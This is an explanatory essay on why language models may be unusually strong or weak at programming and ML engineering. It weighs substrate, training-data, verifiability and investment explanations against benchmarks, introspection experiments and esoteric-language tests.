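# Why AI systems may be unusually strong or weak at software and machine-learning engineering

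## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, including program code. They now write most of the code at the laboratories that build them: 90% at Anthropic, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), and roughly 80% at OpenAI, by its president's estimate in The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). AI might be good at programming because it is itself a program, or because of how people have trained it and what they wanted from it. The answer matters for predicting how fast AI could improve itself and which security threats come first.

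Forecasters have long disagreed about when machines would be able to program. In the 1960s the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought programming was more likely to die out as an occupation than to become all-powerful. "More and more, computers will program themselves," he wrote. The AI researcher Andrew Ng attacked this line as bad career advice in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025). *What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) gave a more specific reason to expect early success, proposing a built-in sense for code that would do for programs what vision does for scenes.

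Others expected software work to be among the last to be automated. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, described each by nine measures of dexterity, creativity and social skill, and used a statistical classifier to extend the labels to 702 occupations. Application developers got a 4.2% probability of computerisation and computer research scientists 1.5%, the same as chief executives. Cashiers and telemarketers were above 70%. Frey and Osborne wrote that the scale "can be seen as a rough timeline", and they attributed the low figures for science and engineering to the creativity such work requires. The estimates varied widely within software work, however, as "computer programmers", a separate category in the American statistics, got 48%.

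The same split appears in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey answered by 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016. Depending on their region, respondents expected machines to replace truck drivers in 10 to 13 years, surgeons in 31 to 46 and AI researchers in 80 to 124. But they expected machines to write readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as sorting in only 8.2 years, compared with 43.4 for publishable mathematical research. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, the aggregate forecast was at least a 50% chance that by 2028 an AI could, without help, build a payment-processing site from scratch, or download a language model and train it further.

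Practitioners also misjudged the order in which fields would fall to AI. Griffith, an engineer for 35 years, writes in *Why Software Development Fell to AI First* of having expected software to be last. A typo that wouldn't ruin a legal brief will often break a program, so a machine that was right nine times in ten seemed more useful in almost any other field.

### How language models learn and act

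A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training. The developer collects a huge body of text and code and cuts it into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

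The usual penalty at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the real next token. In Python, programmers nearly always follow `import numpy as` with `np`. When they do, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave `np` a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. Knowing grammar, facts and programming habits helps lower the penalty, so the model learns them over trillions of tokens. This stage doesn't require the model to run a program or find out whether one works.

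Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later, usually after a shorter stage in which the model imitates example answers. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries eight times to repair a faulty program and two of the repairs pass the program's tests. Training then makes the choices that led to those two repairs more likely and the choices that led to the six failures less likely. If all eight had failed, there would have been no success to reinforce, so RL needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. The grader can be a person, another model or an ordinary program, and its cost limits how many attempts a developer can afford.

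A trained model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by placing it inside a program that carries out the commands in that text and returns the results as more text. Griffith describes a coding agent that writes a function, runs the tests, reads the error message, fixes the bug and runs the tests again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used early chatbots for short snippets that they pasted into their editors. Later, agents edited entire files, and by mid-2026 they ran code themselves and passed hours of work to other agents.

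Quick feedback can help a model both during training and during use, but Griffith treats these as a single advantage. Test results during RL permanently change the model's parameters, while test results during use change only its context and can help even a model that was never trained on tests.

### Software, machine learning and research

Software engineering is the work of designing, writing, testing, changing and maintaining programs. ML engineering is the narrower work of building and running the code, data and experiments that produce machine-learning models. An ML engineer might clean a training dataset, keep a training run going across thousands of chips, or find out why a new version of a model scores worse than the old one. Much of this is ordinary programming, but a faulty training program can run to the end without an error message and produce a worse model. AI research here means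 choosing the questions and judging the results. AI R&D covers all the work that makes AI systems better, including ML engineering and AI research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a finer division of AI R&D, developed by the research group Epoch AI, with six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Building and running are mostly ML engineering, and deciding what to work on is research. Design involves both, since it covers research ideas and engineering specifications.

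Anthropic distinguishes tasks by who supplies the goal, which is separate from whether they are engineering or research. A junior engineer is told that the export button is broken and repairs it. A more experienced engineer has to find out why a network slows down under load, and a senior one decides what the team should build next quarter. All three may write code, but the junior engineer is given the goal and most of the method.

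For this reason, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to its share of research. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model R&D in August 2026. "Leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision. Claude was involved in about 90% of the R&D in a weaker sense, doing large chunks of work under close direction. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected a gap of this kind, since they thought engineering tasks would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

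### Good compared with what

"Unusually good at programming" can mean that a model programs better than human experts, better than rival models, or better than it does other tasks. The invented scores below are percentages of tasks solved on two imaginary tests.

| | Programming | Contract law |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 80 | 60 |
| Model A | 90 | 85 |
| Model B | 95 | 70 |
| Model C | 60 | 30 |

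Model A beats the experts at programming but loses to Model B. Whether Model A is better at programming than at law depends on whether we compare its raw scores or its leads over the experts. Its raw score is higher in programming (90 against 85), but its lead is smaller (10 points against 25) because the experts scored lower in law. Model C has the lowest programming score in the table, but relative to the experts it is stronger in programming, where it trails them by 20 points, than in law, where it trails by 30. Model B comes out ahead on every comparison.

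Each comparison suits a different purpose. A firm buying a coding tool wants to know how the tool ranks against rivals. Anyone worried about attacks on software needs the comparison with experts, because a model that outdoes most professionals is dangerous even if it is better still at law. The claim that AI is unusually good at code compares a model's coding with its other skills, so it is about the model's capability profile, meaning how well one AI system does in each of many domains, compared with a stated yardstick. The yardstick has to be stated because, as with Model A, a change of unit can turn a strength into a weakness. Percentage points are a crude unit, since raising a success rate from 90 to 95 percent halves the failures, while raising it from 50 to 55 percent removes a tenth of them.

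Averages over a domain also hide differences between tasks. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for uneven performance across tasks, and *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives the idea a mathematical form. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at scattered points and must estimate the answers in between. For a task between two neighbouring known points, at distances *a* and *b* from them, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is greatest in the middle of a wide gap. Doubling the density of known points halves the typical gap and the typical error, but the wide gaps stay just as wide relative to the narrow ones. The model is stylised and does not measure any real system, but it shows how AI could improve everywhere while its performance stays just as uneven.

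### Four explanations and where they part

The substrate argument is that an AI should be especially good at programming because it is itself a program running on a computer. The training-data explanation is that models write code well because pretraining text contains so much of it. The verifiability explanation is that RL on programming is unusually productive because a computer can check many attempts cheaply, quickly and reliably. The investment explanation is that AI developers made coding a priority because it sells and because it speeds up their own work. OpenAI, for example, has publicly set a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

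Griffith offers five similar reasons. The abundance of public code falls under training data, while instant feedback, reproducible environments and automated checks fall under verifiability. The remaining reason, that code is text and language models work in text, is much weaker than the substrate argument it may resemble, since contracts and novels are text too.

All four explanations can be made to fit any skill that models already have. Their predictions differ more clearly when a task has some of programming's usual advantages but not others. The table shows what each explanation would predict in four such cases if it alone accounted for how well models perform.

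| Test case | Substrate | Training data | Verifiability | Developers' investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A programming language with almost no public code | Nearly as good as in popular languages | Much worse than in popular languages | Poor at first, with fast gains once RL can grade attempts by running them | Poor, unless a developer makes it a target |
| Mathematics | No special advantage | Good in proportion to the mathematics in the pretraining text | Good where a computer can check the answer or proof, weaker elsewhere | Good from the time developers spend heavily on it |
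| Operating a graphical screen | Worse than doing the same job through code | Poor, because few public records pair people's clicks with their results | Good where a program can inspect the outcome | Poor until developers pay for it, then fast gains |
| Frontier ML research | Good, because the object of study is software | Worse than ordinary software, because companies keep their newest methods private | Good at raising a fixed score, poor at choosing questions | Good, because leading laboratories aim at it |

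Testing a model on a rare language best separates the effect of substrate from that of training data. A model with a feel for programs in general should need little more than the manual to work in an obscure language. The test is weak, though, if the language differs from Python mainly in its keywords, because the model could then translate what it already knows.

Mathematics can help test whether being a program matters when answers are easy to check. If models do as well at checkable mathematics as at code, relative to experts, there is no extra advantage at code for the substrate argument to explain. Problems in ordinary notation with a definite numerical answer make a cleaner comparison than proofs written for a computer to check, because those proofs are a kind of code.

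The explanations can all be partly true, and the causes can strengthen one another. A company that invests in coding buys data and builds graders, so investment acts largely through training data and verifiability. Easy grading is also a reason to invest. Evidence that automatic tests matter is therefore not evidence against investment. An experiment could separate the causes by changing one and holding the rest fixed, for example by training two models that differ only in how much code is in their training data. Investment is the hardest of the four explanations to refute, because someone can nearly always find spending behind a skill after it has appeared. Testing it requires figures for the spending, or at least dates, that do not depend on the skill being explained.

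Outsiders can seldom run such experiments on the systems that matter most. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, notes that training code and dataset size are no longer disclosed for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Independent researchers can train smaller models and control everything that goes into them, but they then have to argue that the result carries over to models many times larger. Benchmarks and records of real use cover the largest models but don't show what went into training them.

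## The argument that a program should be good at programming

The substrate argument began as part of a plan for building an AI. In his May 2000 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky proposed a sense for code, which he called a "codic cortex" and intended as an exact analogy with the brain's visual cortex. The visual cortex turns differences in brightness into edges, and then into surfaces and objects, before the mind considers what the objects are for. A codic cortex would start with small features of a program, such as a line that follows a pointer (a stored memory address) without checking that the address is valid, and build up to large features such as modularity. It would leave the rest of the mind to decide what a program should do and to invent and write one that does it.

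Yudkowsky contrasted an AI that has a codic cortex, a sense for code, with a person reading a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The person works out what each line is supposed to do, combines those conclusions into an argument about the whole, and in anything but a tiny program loses track of how the argument matches the code. The AI would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory. Yudkowsky suggested that it could do this by simulating each line on a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. For a line that divides a total by the number of items, the results would include the crash on an empty list, even if nobody had thought to look for it. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, shares some features of a codic cortex but is not one, because a sense has to belong to a larger mind that forms concepts from what it perceives.

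Two years later, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky included this component, now called a "codic modality", in a design for a whole mind. The design had five layers: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The modality could cover everything from a simple teaching language to the machine code of the AI's own hardware. Humans have no such modality, and Yudkowsky compared human programmers to blind painters with no visual cortex who fill in the picture one pixel at a time. An AI with a codic modality might therefore beat people at programming while its general intelligence was still "relatively primitive".

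The 2002 paper also explains why an early lead in programming would matter. Yudkowsky, crediting a 2001 talk by Peter Voss, described a mind's capability profile as an "ability surface" with hills and spikes. Being unusually good at chess doesn't improve a mind's other abilities, but being unusually good at learning or self-improvement tends to. Programming skill also tends to improve other abilities if the AI can reprogram itself.

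### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. People have no evolved sense for code.
2. Designers can give an AI such a sense.
3. With it, the AI becomes good at programming before it becomes good at most other things.
4. The AI can use this skill to improve itself.

The first premise is hard to dispute as biology, since none of our distant ancestors wrote programs, but it doesn't follow that people program far below what is possible. We have no evolved sense for chess either, and Yudkowsky himself attributed Garry Kasparov's play to an ordinary visual cortex and very powerful learned concepts. Programmers also learn concepts, and they build tools. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, replying to Yudkowsky in Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex*, recalled punching his first 10,000 lines of code into paper cards. A few lines in a modern language do what took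 a box of cards in the 1970s. Hall saw no reason why improving a mind by learning new ideas should work less well than rearranging what it is made of.

Nobody has built a codic modality by hand, and Yudkowsky thought one unlikely in the early stages of an AI project. The difficulty, as the online essay *Sensory modality for code* shows, is that a sense for code has to separate what a program does from how it is written. A programmer can store a stack of items in one continuous block of memory or as a chain of linked records, and the two programs look different but do the same job. (Yudkowsky used this pair in 2002 as an example of something AI could not yet work out for itself.) The essay suggests replacing groups of lines with boxes labelled by function, and then grouping the boxes, but its author could not see how to produce the labels. A perfect sense for code is impossible, though human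 vision is not perfect either. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what that program computes.

Hall objected mainly to the third premise. The hard part of programming is designing new concepts and representations and understanding whatever the program is about, although much low-level programming is bookkeeping, which computers do far faster than people. Someone writing a payroll system, for example, has to understand tax rules as well as loops and pointers. Hall concluded that programming is "AI-complete", meaning that it takes the whole of general intelligence, and that a mind was unlikely to have an organ much better at programming than the mind is at everything else. Hall was also thinking of automatic programming, a branch of AI that tried until the early 1980s to turn English specifications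 into working code. A mentor of Hall's who had worked on the last such project said the field collapsed because no system could understand the English without general AI.

Hall has turned out to be partly right. The systems that now turn English into code are language models, which learned from text on every subject and were not given a separate component for programs. But a general system can still be better at some skills than others, so this doesn't settle whether these systems are better at programming than at other tasks. Hall and Yudkowsky also disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky never thought that a codic modality would work without general intelligence around it, and they differ over how much it would need.

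On the fourth premise, Hall pointed out that an AI improving its own code would have to outdo a whole sector of very able people who have each spent a career on one of the thousands of techniques involved. Hall added that a human-level AI would need to know only as much about AI as the average person, who knows nothing about it. That remark does not describe today's language models, which were trained on a great deal of published AI research. A more serious problem is that the premise treats the AI's mind as source code, which is not how today's systems store what they know.

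Yudkowsky argued that an AI's advantage at programming would come from a deliberately built sense, not simply from being software. The 2002 paper lists some real advantages of computer programs, such as speed and freedom from boredom, but warns that a real AI might not have them. It compares judging such an AI by the usual traits of computers to judging people by the traits of amoebas. A version of the argument that goes straight from "it is a program" to "it will program well" leaves out the premise that somebody builds this sense.

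### Applying the argument to neural networks

Being a program could help an AI with programming because it is made of code, because it works in a digital environment, or because it has access to its own workings. The AI that Yudkowsky had in mind would have had all three advantages, but a language model can have some without the others.

The part of a language model that people write is a fairly short program that mostly specifies which numbers to multiply and add. Nearly all of the model's knowledge is in its parameters, or weights, which are not source code in any useful sense. Programmers write source code for other people to read, with names and comments. Each statement has a definite job, and a reader can often work out what deleting it would change. A weight has no name, and its effect depends on a great many other weights. One fact may be spread across millions of weights, each of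 which also helps store unrelated facts.

Yudkowsky described much the same contrast in a 2002 paper. Flipping a random bit in a running program usually does far more damage than a similar disturbance to a neural network, which tends to keep working, only slightly worse. He counted this tolerance among the strengths of brains. Language models share it, so in this respect they are more like brains than like the programs they write.

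A model's input does not include its weights either. The input is a sequence of tokens, which the weights process. Giving the model a file of its weights would not help much. *CWM* (2025) describes Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion weights and can take in about 131,000 tokens at a time. Even at one token per weight, it would have to read the file in about 244,000 parts. It could write a program to analyse the file instead, but a human researcher or a different model could do that too.

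Working in a digital environment is a more solid advantage. A coding agent can do all its work through text, and developers can copy and reset its environment at will. For the Code World Model, Meta's team prepared more than 35,000 ready-to-run copies of software projects, and its training system could run tens of thousands of code snippets per second. But these benefits come from the kind of work, not from the AI being a program. Bookkeeping through text commands would offer many of them, while a program that steers a robot gets far fewer.

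Models also have to learn the tools and formats they program with, even if an AI is, as Yudkowsky put it, "native to the world of programming". SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, which a model has to fix so that the project's tests pass. The Code World Model had already trained on 3 million records of agents at work, but at first it fixed hardly any of these problems because it kept making mistakes in a new format for reasoning and giving commands. Rounds of training on its own successful attempts then took an intermediate version from 30% to 37% and then 43%. The finished model solved 53.9% with the tools it had practised on, but 37.6% with one outside set of tools and between 36.0% and 42.6% with another, a loss of between a fifth and a third of its successes.

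### Predicting what a program will do

A system with a codic modality should be able to tell what a program will do without running it. Researchers test this by giving a model some code and an input and asking for the output. *CRUXEval* (2024) did so with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. GPT-4, then the best model, predicted 63% of the outputs, and in 67% of cases it found an input that would produce a given output. The best open models scored 44% and 47% on the two tasks, despite having trained on huge quantities of code, which seldom records what happened when someone ran it.

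To supply the missing information, Meta ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the values of the local variables as each line executed. For `x = 3` followed by `x = x * 2`, the record, called a trace, would show that `x` is 3 after the first line and 6 after the second. Training on traces resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion of simulating every line on sample inputs, except that the model learns the results during training. Meta's Code World Model correctly predicted 94.3% of the CRUXEval outputs, so a neural network can learn something like a sense for code, at least for short functions.

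To test whether this makes it a better programmer, the team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, using different data in the last part of pretraining. All three in the table were also trained on records of code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects.

| Extra training data | CRUXEval outputs predicted | SWE-bench Verified problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 18.6% |
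| Traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Traces and records of agents at work | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Training on the traces made the models much better at predicting what code does but no better at repairing real software, where the difference of 0.2 points amounts to one problem in 500. Training on records of agents at work did help with repairs. The trace experiment is the closest thing to a direct test of the third premise, and its result goes against it. However, the models were small and had no RL, which might have taught them to use the new skill. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports better results from models that simulate their own programs, but only on contest problems that fit in a single file, and the simulation struggles with arithmetic such as multiplying large numbers. Contest problems also come with a full statement of what the program must do. Repairing a large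 project involves finding the right file and working out what its users wanted, and Hall would have expected a sense for code to help little with that.

Long executions are still hard for stronger models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models from four families on 400 cases, drawn mainly from programming contests and textbook algorithms, without letting them run any code. Each program had one input that led to a short run and another that led to a longer one. In one case, the main loop repeats 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. The models had to predict the program's output and the values of certain variables partway through the loop and just after it. The table shows the results for the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning (the working it writes out before answering) set to high and to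 the minimum.

| Question | High reasoning | Minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the short run | 93.0% | 46.2% |
| Output of the long run | 77.0% | 32.9% |
| Variables during the loop | 65.5% | 7.8% |
| Variables after the loop | 63.5% | 12.6% |

The drop is not purely an effect of length, because longer inputs can also bring different branches and larger numbers. The gap between the columns is better evidence about substrate, since a model that perceived programs as we perceive a scene should do fairly well without writing out its working. The model seems to depend on going through the program step by step, much like Yudkowsky's human reader of tic-tac-toe. Programmers would also struggle to follow a thousand-step loop in their heads, so the scores do not show that models are worse than people. But an ordinary Python interpreter makes no such mistakes, and running on the same kind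 of machine gives a model none of that accuracy. On 30 inputs to a single routine from a widely used library, the best model answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the others none.

Models also have trouble separating what a program does from how it is written, the problem left unresolved in the online essay. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on different programs that do the same thing and found that accuracy varied significantly from one version to another. The models sometimes gave the right final output after getting the intermediate steps wrong.

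An agent can make up for much of this by running the code, which easily gives it the exact answer. A good sense for code would help most when running the code is slow or impossible, such as when planning a training run that takes weeks or a program that hasn't been written yet.

### Reporting on one's own workings

Access to its own workings would matter most to an AI that was trying to improve itself. Asking a model how it reached an answer is a poor test of such access, because it may simply produce the kind of explanation that people give. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead tested whether a model could detect a change to its activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers pass on as it processes text. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, recorded the activations of a Claude model reading text in capital letters and subtracted those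 for a control text, leaving a pattern that stands for "all caps". Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Control trials had no injection.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before the injected pattern could have shown up in their answers, so they cannot have inferred it from what they had written. In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation. The model normally called the word an accident, but accepted it as intended if Lindsey had also planted a "bread" pattern in its earlier activations. Some reports therefore depend on internal states. However, Lindsey stresses that failures "remain the norm" and that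 other details in the models' answers, such as how the injected thought felt, may be invented.

Later studies have confirmed the causal link, but they don't make the ability look dependable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's hidden activations while keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports changed too. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted a pain state that altered a model's behaviour, and researchers could still detect the state in its activations at the point where it formed its answer. But when asked about the state, the model reported pain no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The model could learn to name the state without error, so the information was present but did not reach its answers by default.

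A model trained to report its internal states can learn to produce the reports without using the internal signal they are supposed to describe. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that this happened with ordinary training on examples. The reports came to depend on the signal only when the researchers altered it during training.

For self-improvement, a model's ability to report on itself matters less than whether it knows more about itself than an outsider could find out. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the idea that models have such knowledge the "privileged access hypothesis". The evidence is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. But *In-Context Neurofeedback*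 (2026) describes a model that seemed to know its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Its answers followed the style of the text it had just written, which anyone could read, rather than the actual setting. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison in which models judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their judgments matched the probabilities they gave those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

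A model that can notice a planted concept is still far from knowing how its network computes. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe even the methods they use for calculations. In the injection experiments, the researcher could read and change the activations directly, while the best models recognised about one planted pattern in five. People who hold a model's files therefore have better access to its workings than the model does. A model could use the same tools on itself, but it could equally use them on another model, and so could a human researcher. Being the system under study gives a model little advantage, so any advantage it has in improving AI would have to come from its skill at ML engineering and research.

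## How much training data is code and what difference it makes

Models may be good at programming because they were trained on a lot of code, rather than because they are programs themselves. Researchers have tested this explanation by changing the share of code in the training data and by asking models to program in languages that hardly anyone uses.

### Published shares

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one of the fullest recent accounts of a model's training data. The model's main pretraining stage used 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 409 billion (6.9%) were code from GitHub. Web pages supplied 76.1% and academic PDFs 13.6%. The table also includes figures for SmolLM3 and Marin from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), for a German and English model from *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model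 for German and English* (2026), and for Meta's older Llama models from *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025).

| Model | Code as a share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|
| German and English model (2026) | 14.6% |
| Olmo 3 | 6.9% |
| SmolLM3 | 12.0% |
| Marin | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 | 17% |
| Llama 2 | 8% |
| Llama 1 | about 5% |

The figures for Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and Marin cover only the first stage of pretraining. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter stage with many worked coding and mathematics problems. Shares like these can also miss code in ordinary web pages, such as tutorials and forum answers. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA extracted 428 billion tokens from web pages containing code, about three times the 137 billion tokens of GitHub code available to the Olmo team.

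The share of code in training data also reflects what the developer wanted. Code was only 1.5% of the text that the Olmo team had collected. The team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict how any mixture would affect scores on a set of tests, and picked the one with the best predicted average. Coding was one of the skills tested, and the final mixture repeated the code about three times. The developers of the German and English model also trained on their human-written code three times, and about a third of their code tokens came from synthetic datasets, which other models had helped to write. Training data and investment are therefore hard to separate even when a developer publishes everything.

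Outsiders don't know what share of the leading closed models' training data is code. The published shares also don't come from the open models that are best at coding. In the Olmo team's own comparison, the larger version of Olmo 3 averages 39.7% on a group of coding tests, while Qwen 2.5 and Seed, two models of similar size, average 48.3% and 54.9%. The makers of Qwen 2.5 and Seed released the weights but not the full training data.

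### What public code contains and what it leaves out

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program shows the wrong day in New Zealand. The project's public records may include the report, the discussion, the three lines a programmer changed, a note explaining the change, and a new test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Training data that includes all of this contains a problem, a solution and evidence that the solution works. By comparison, a published contract seldom comes with the client's instructions or a record of how it held up in court.

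Developers add more code-related material to training data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of 10.6 trillion tokens that includes source files and web pages with code, as well as summaries of what code does, tests, descriptions of changes, code reviews, and translations between programming languages. Much of this material is synthetic.

Public code has gaps too. Most companies keep their code private, and the leading AI laboratories do the same with their newest methods. Engineers often debate designs in meetings, and a repository preserves the chosen design much better than the rejected ones or the reasons for rejecting them. A model can therefore train on thousands of finished systems without learning much about how their designers chose between alternatives.

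Plentiful training text on a subject doesn't guarantee accurate knowledge of it. *CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on about 1,500 short factual questions about programming, with answers that experts checked against documentation. GPT-5 scored highest of the proprietary models listed, at 67.2%, but got only 47.5% on web technologies, which programmers have written about extensively. Remembering exactly what a setting does is a different skill from writing a working web page, and an agent can look the setting up.

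### Changing the share of code

Comparing finished models is a poor way to measure the effect of code data. According to the survey that gives the Llama figures, Llama 3 is better at step-by-step reasoning than Llama 2 because it was trained on more code. But Meta also improved the quality and variety of the data and trained at a larger scale.

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, controlled for such differences. They trained models of about 374 million parameters on mixtures of English web text and GitHub code. In one set of models, the total stayed at 132 billion tokens while the share of code went from 0 to 90%, so more code meant less English. In the other, every model read 132 billion tokens of English, and the researchers added code on top until it made up half of the total. If *m* is the share of code, the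 total in billions of tokens is then

132 / (1 − *m*),

which gives 165 when *m* is 20% and 264 when it is 50%. Since these models trained for longer, Petty and colleagues compared them with models that had read the same total amount of English alone. They trained five copies for each mixture, from different random starting points.

Petty and colleagues found that more code in the training data improved arithmetic and tasks with structured output, such as turning a sentence about a hedgehog eating a cake into a formula that marks the hedgehog as the eater. It could also harm performance on tests of grammar, word forms and world knowledge. They had expected code to help with structure because it follows a strict syntax and reuses the same names in new combinations. They didn't test programming, so their results don't show how much code a model needs in its training data to program well.

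Later work has mostly found the same mixture of gains and losses. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) trained models on nine mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code. In the billion-parameter models, scores on two tests of everyday physical reasoning fell as the share of code rose, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77. Three other tests, including one of social reasoning, showed positive correlations of 0.24 to 0.51. With only nine mixtures, correlations that small could easily be chance, so the losses are better established than the gains, though the correlations don't show how large the losses are.

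*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from many existing models and estimated that 15–25% code is best for reasoning in ordinary language, which is more than most of the models in the table used. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) looked at fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a finished model. It compared four versions of each of 14 models: one with no extra training, and three fine-tuned on code, on ordinary language, or on an equal mixture of the two. The code or mixture version did best on 64% of language tasks and 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks. One of those two versions would do best about half the time by chance, so the result for language tasks is modest.

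Fewer of these experiments address programming itself. *Dolma* (2024) compared models trained on data with 0%, 5% and 15% code, and found that one trained only on web text was poor at predicting code. Two generations of Olmo provide a larger but uncontrolled comparison. More than 95% of the older model's pretraining data was web text, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The newer model scored 39.7% on the Olmo team's coding tests, compared with 20.5% for the older one, but scored lower on a test of medical exam questions, at 53.8% compared with 62.2%. The team had also changed much else, including the worked problems added late in training. Models clearly need code data to code well, but none of these experiments shows how much worse a leading model would be at coding with half as much.

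### Languages that hardly anyone uses

Researchers can use rare programming languages to test models whose training data is secret. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in five "esoteric" languages, invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, each one character long, which move along a tape of numbers and change them. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six of the problem's tests.

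The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, and every problem solved in the main tests came from the easiest quarter. The models had the language's documentation. Adding three solved examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, and allowing eight attempts hardly helped. The best results came from returning the interpreter's output to the model and letting it revise its program up to five times.

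Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 GitHub projects labelled as Python, 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck, and 125 or fewer for each of the other four languages. They attribute the gap in scores mainly to this scarcity and to the lack of any commercial reason to train models on such languages. Taken alone, the result fits the training-data explanation much better than the substrate argument.

Within months, a follow-up study produced different results. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in order, kept its files from one problem to the next, could run its programs any number of times, and had three chances to pass hidden tests. The table compares GPT-5.4's best score in the original benchmark with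 its score as an agent.

| Language | What programs look like | GitHub projects | Original benchmark | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | Characters on a grid, run in any direction | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | Chains of functions without variables | 25 | 1.2% | Not tested |
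| Shakespeare | The dialogue of a play | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

Tools alone don't account for the change, since an earlier agent on Sharma and Chopra's project page reached only 13.8% on Brainfuck. The stronger agents in the follow-up often wrote a Python program to print the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code they needed, instead of writing that code by hand. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck and passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each position on the tape and reuse the code for printing a number, whereas in Brainfuck it had to keep track of every position itself.

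When Sharma and colleagues banned agents from writing programs in other languages to generate Brainfuck code, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Replacing Python with JavaScript or Rust lowered the scores much less, so having a familiar language to write in mattered more than which language it was. Explaining the method to weaker agents in words barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the explanation, but 64 when given a small library of working generator code. The smaller Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the library.

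Knowledge of common languages therefore made up for much of the missing knowledge of rare ones. This makes the training-data explanation harder to test, even with languages that look nothing like Python. But GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems without a generator, compared with 5 in the original benchmark, so it also learned a good deal from running programs and seeing the results.

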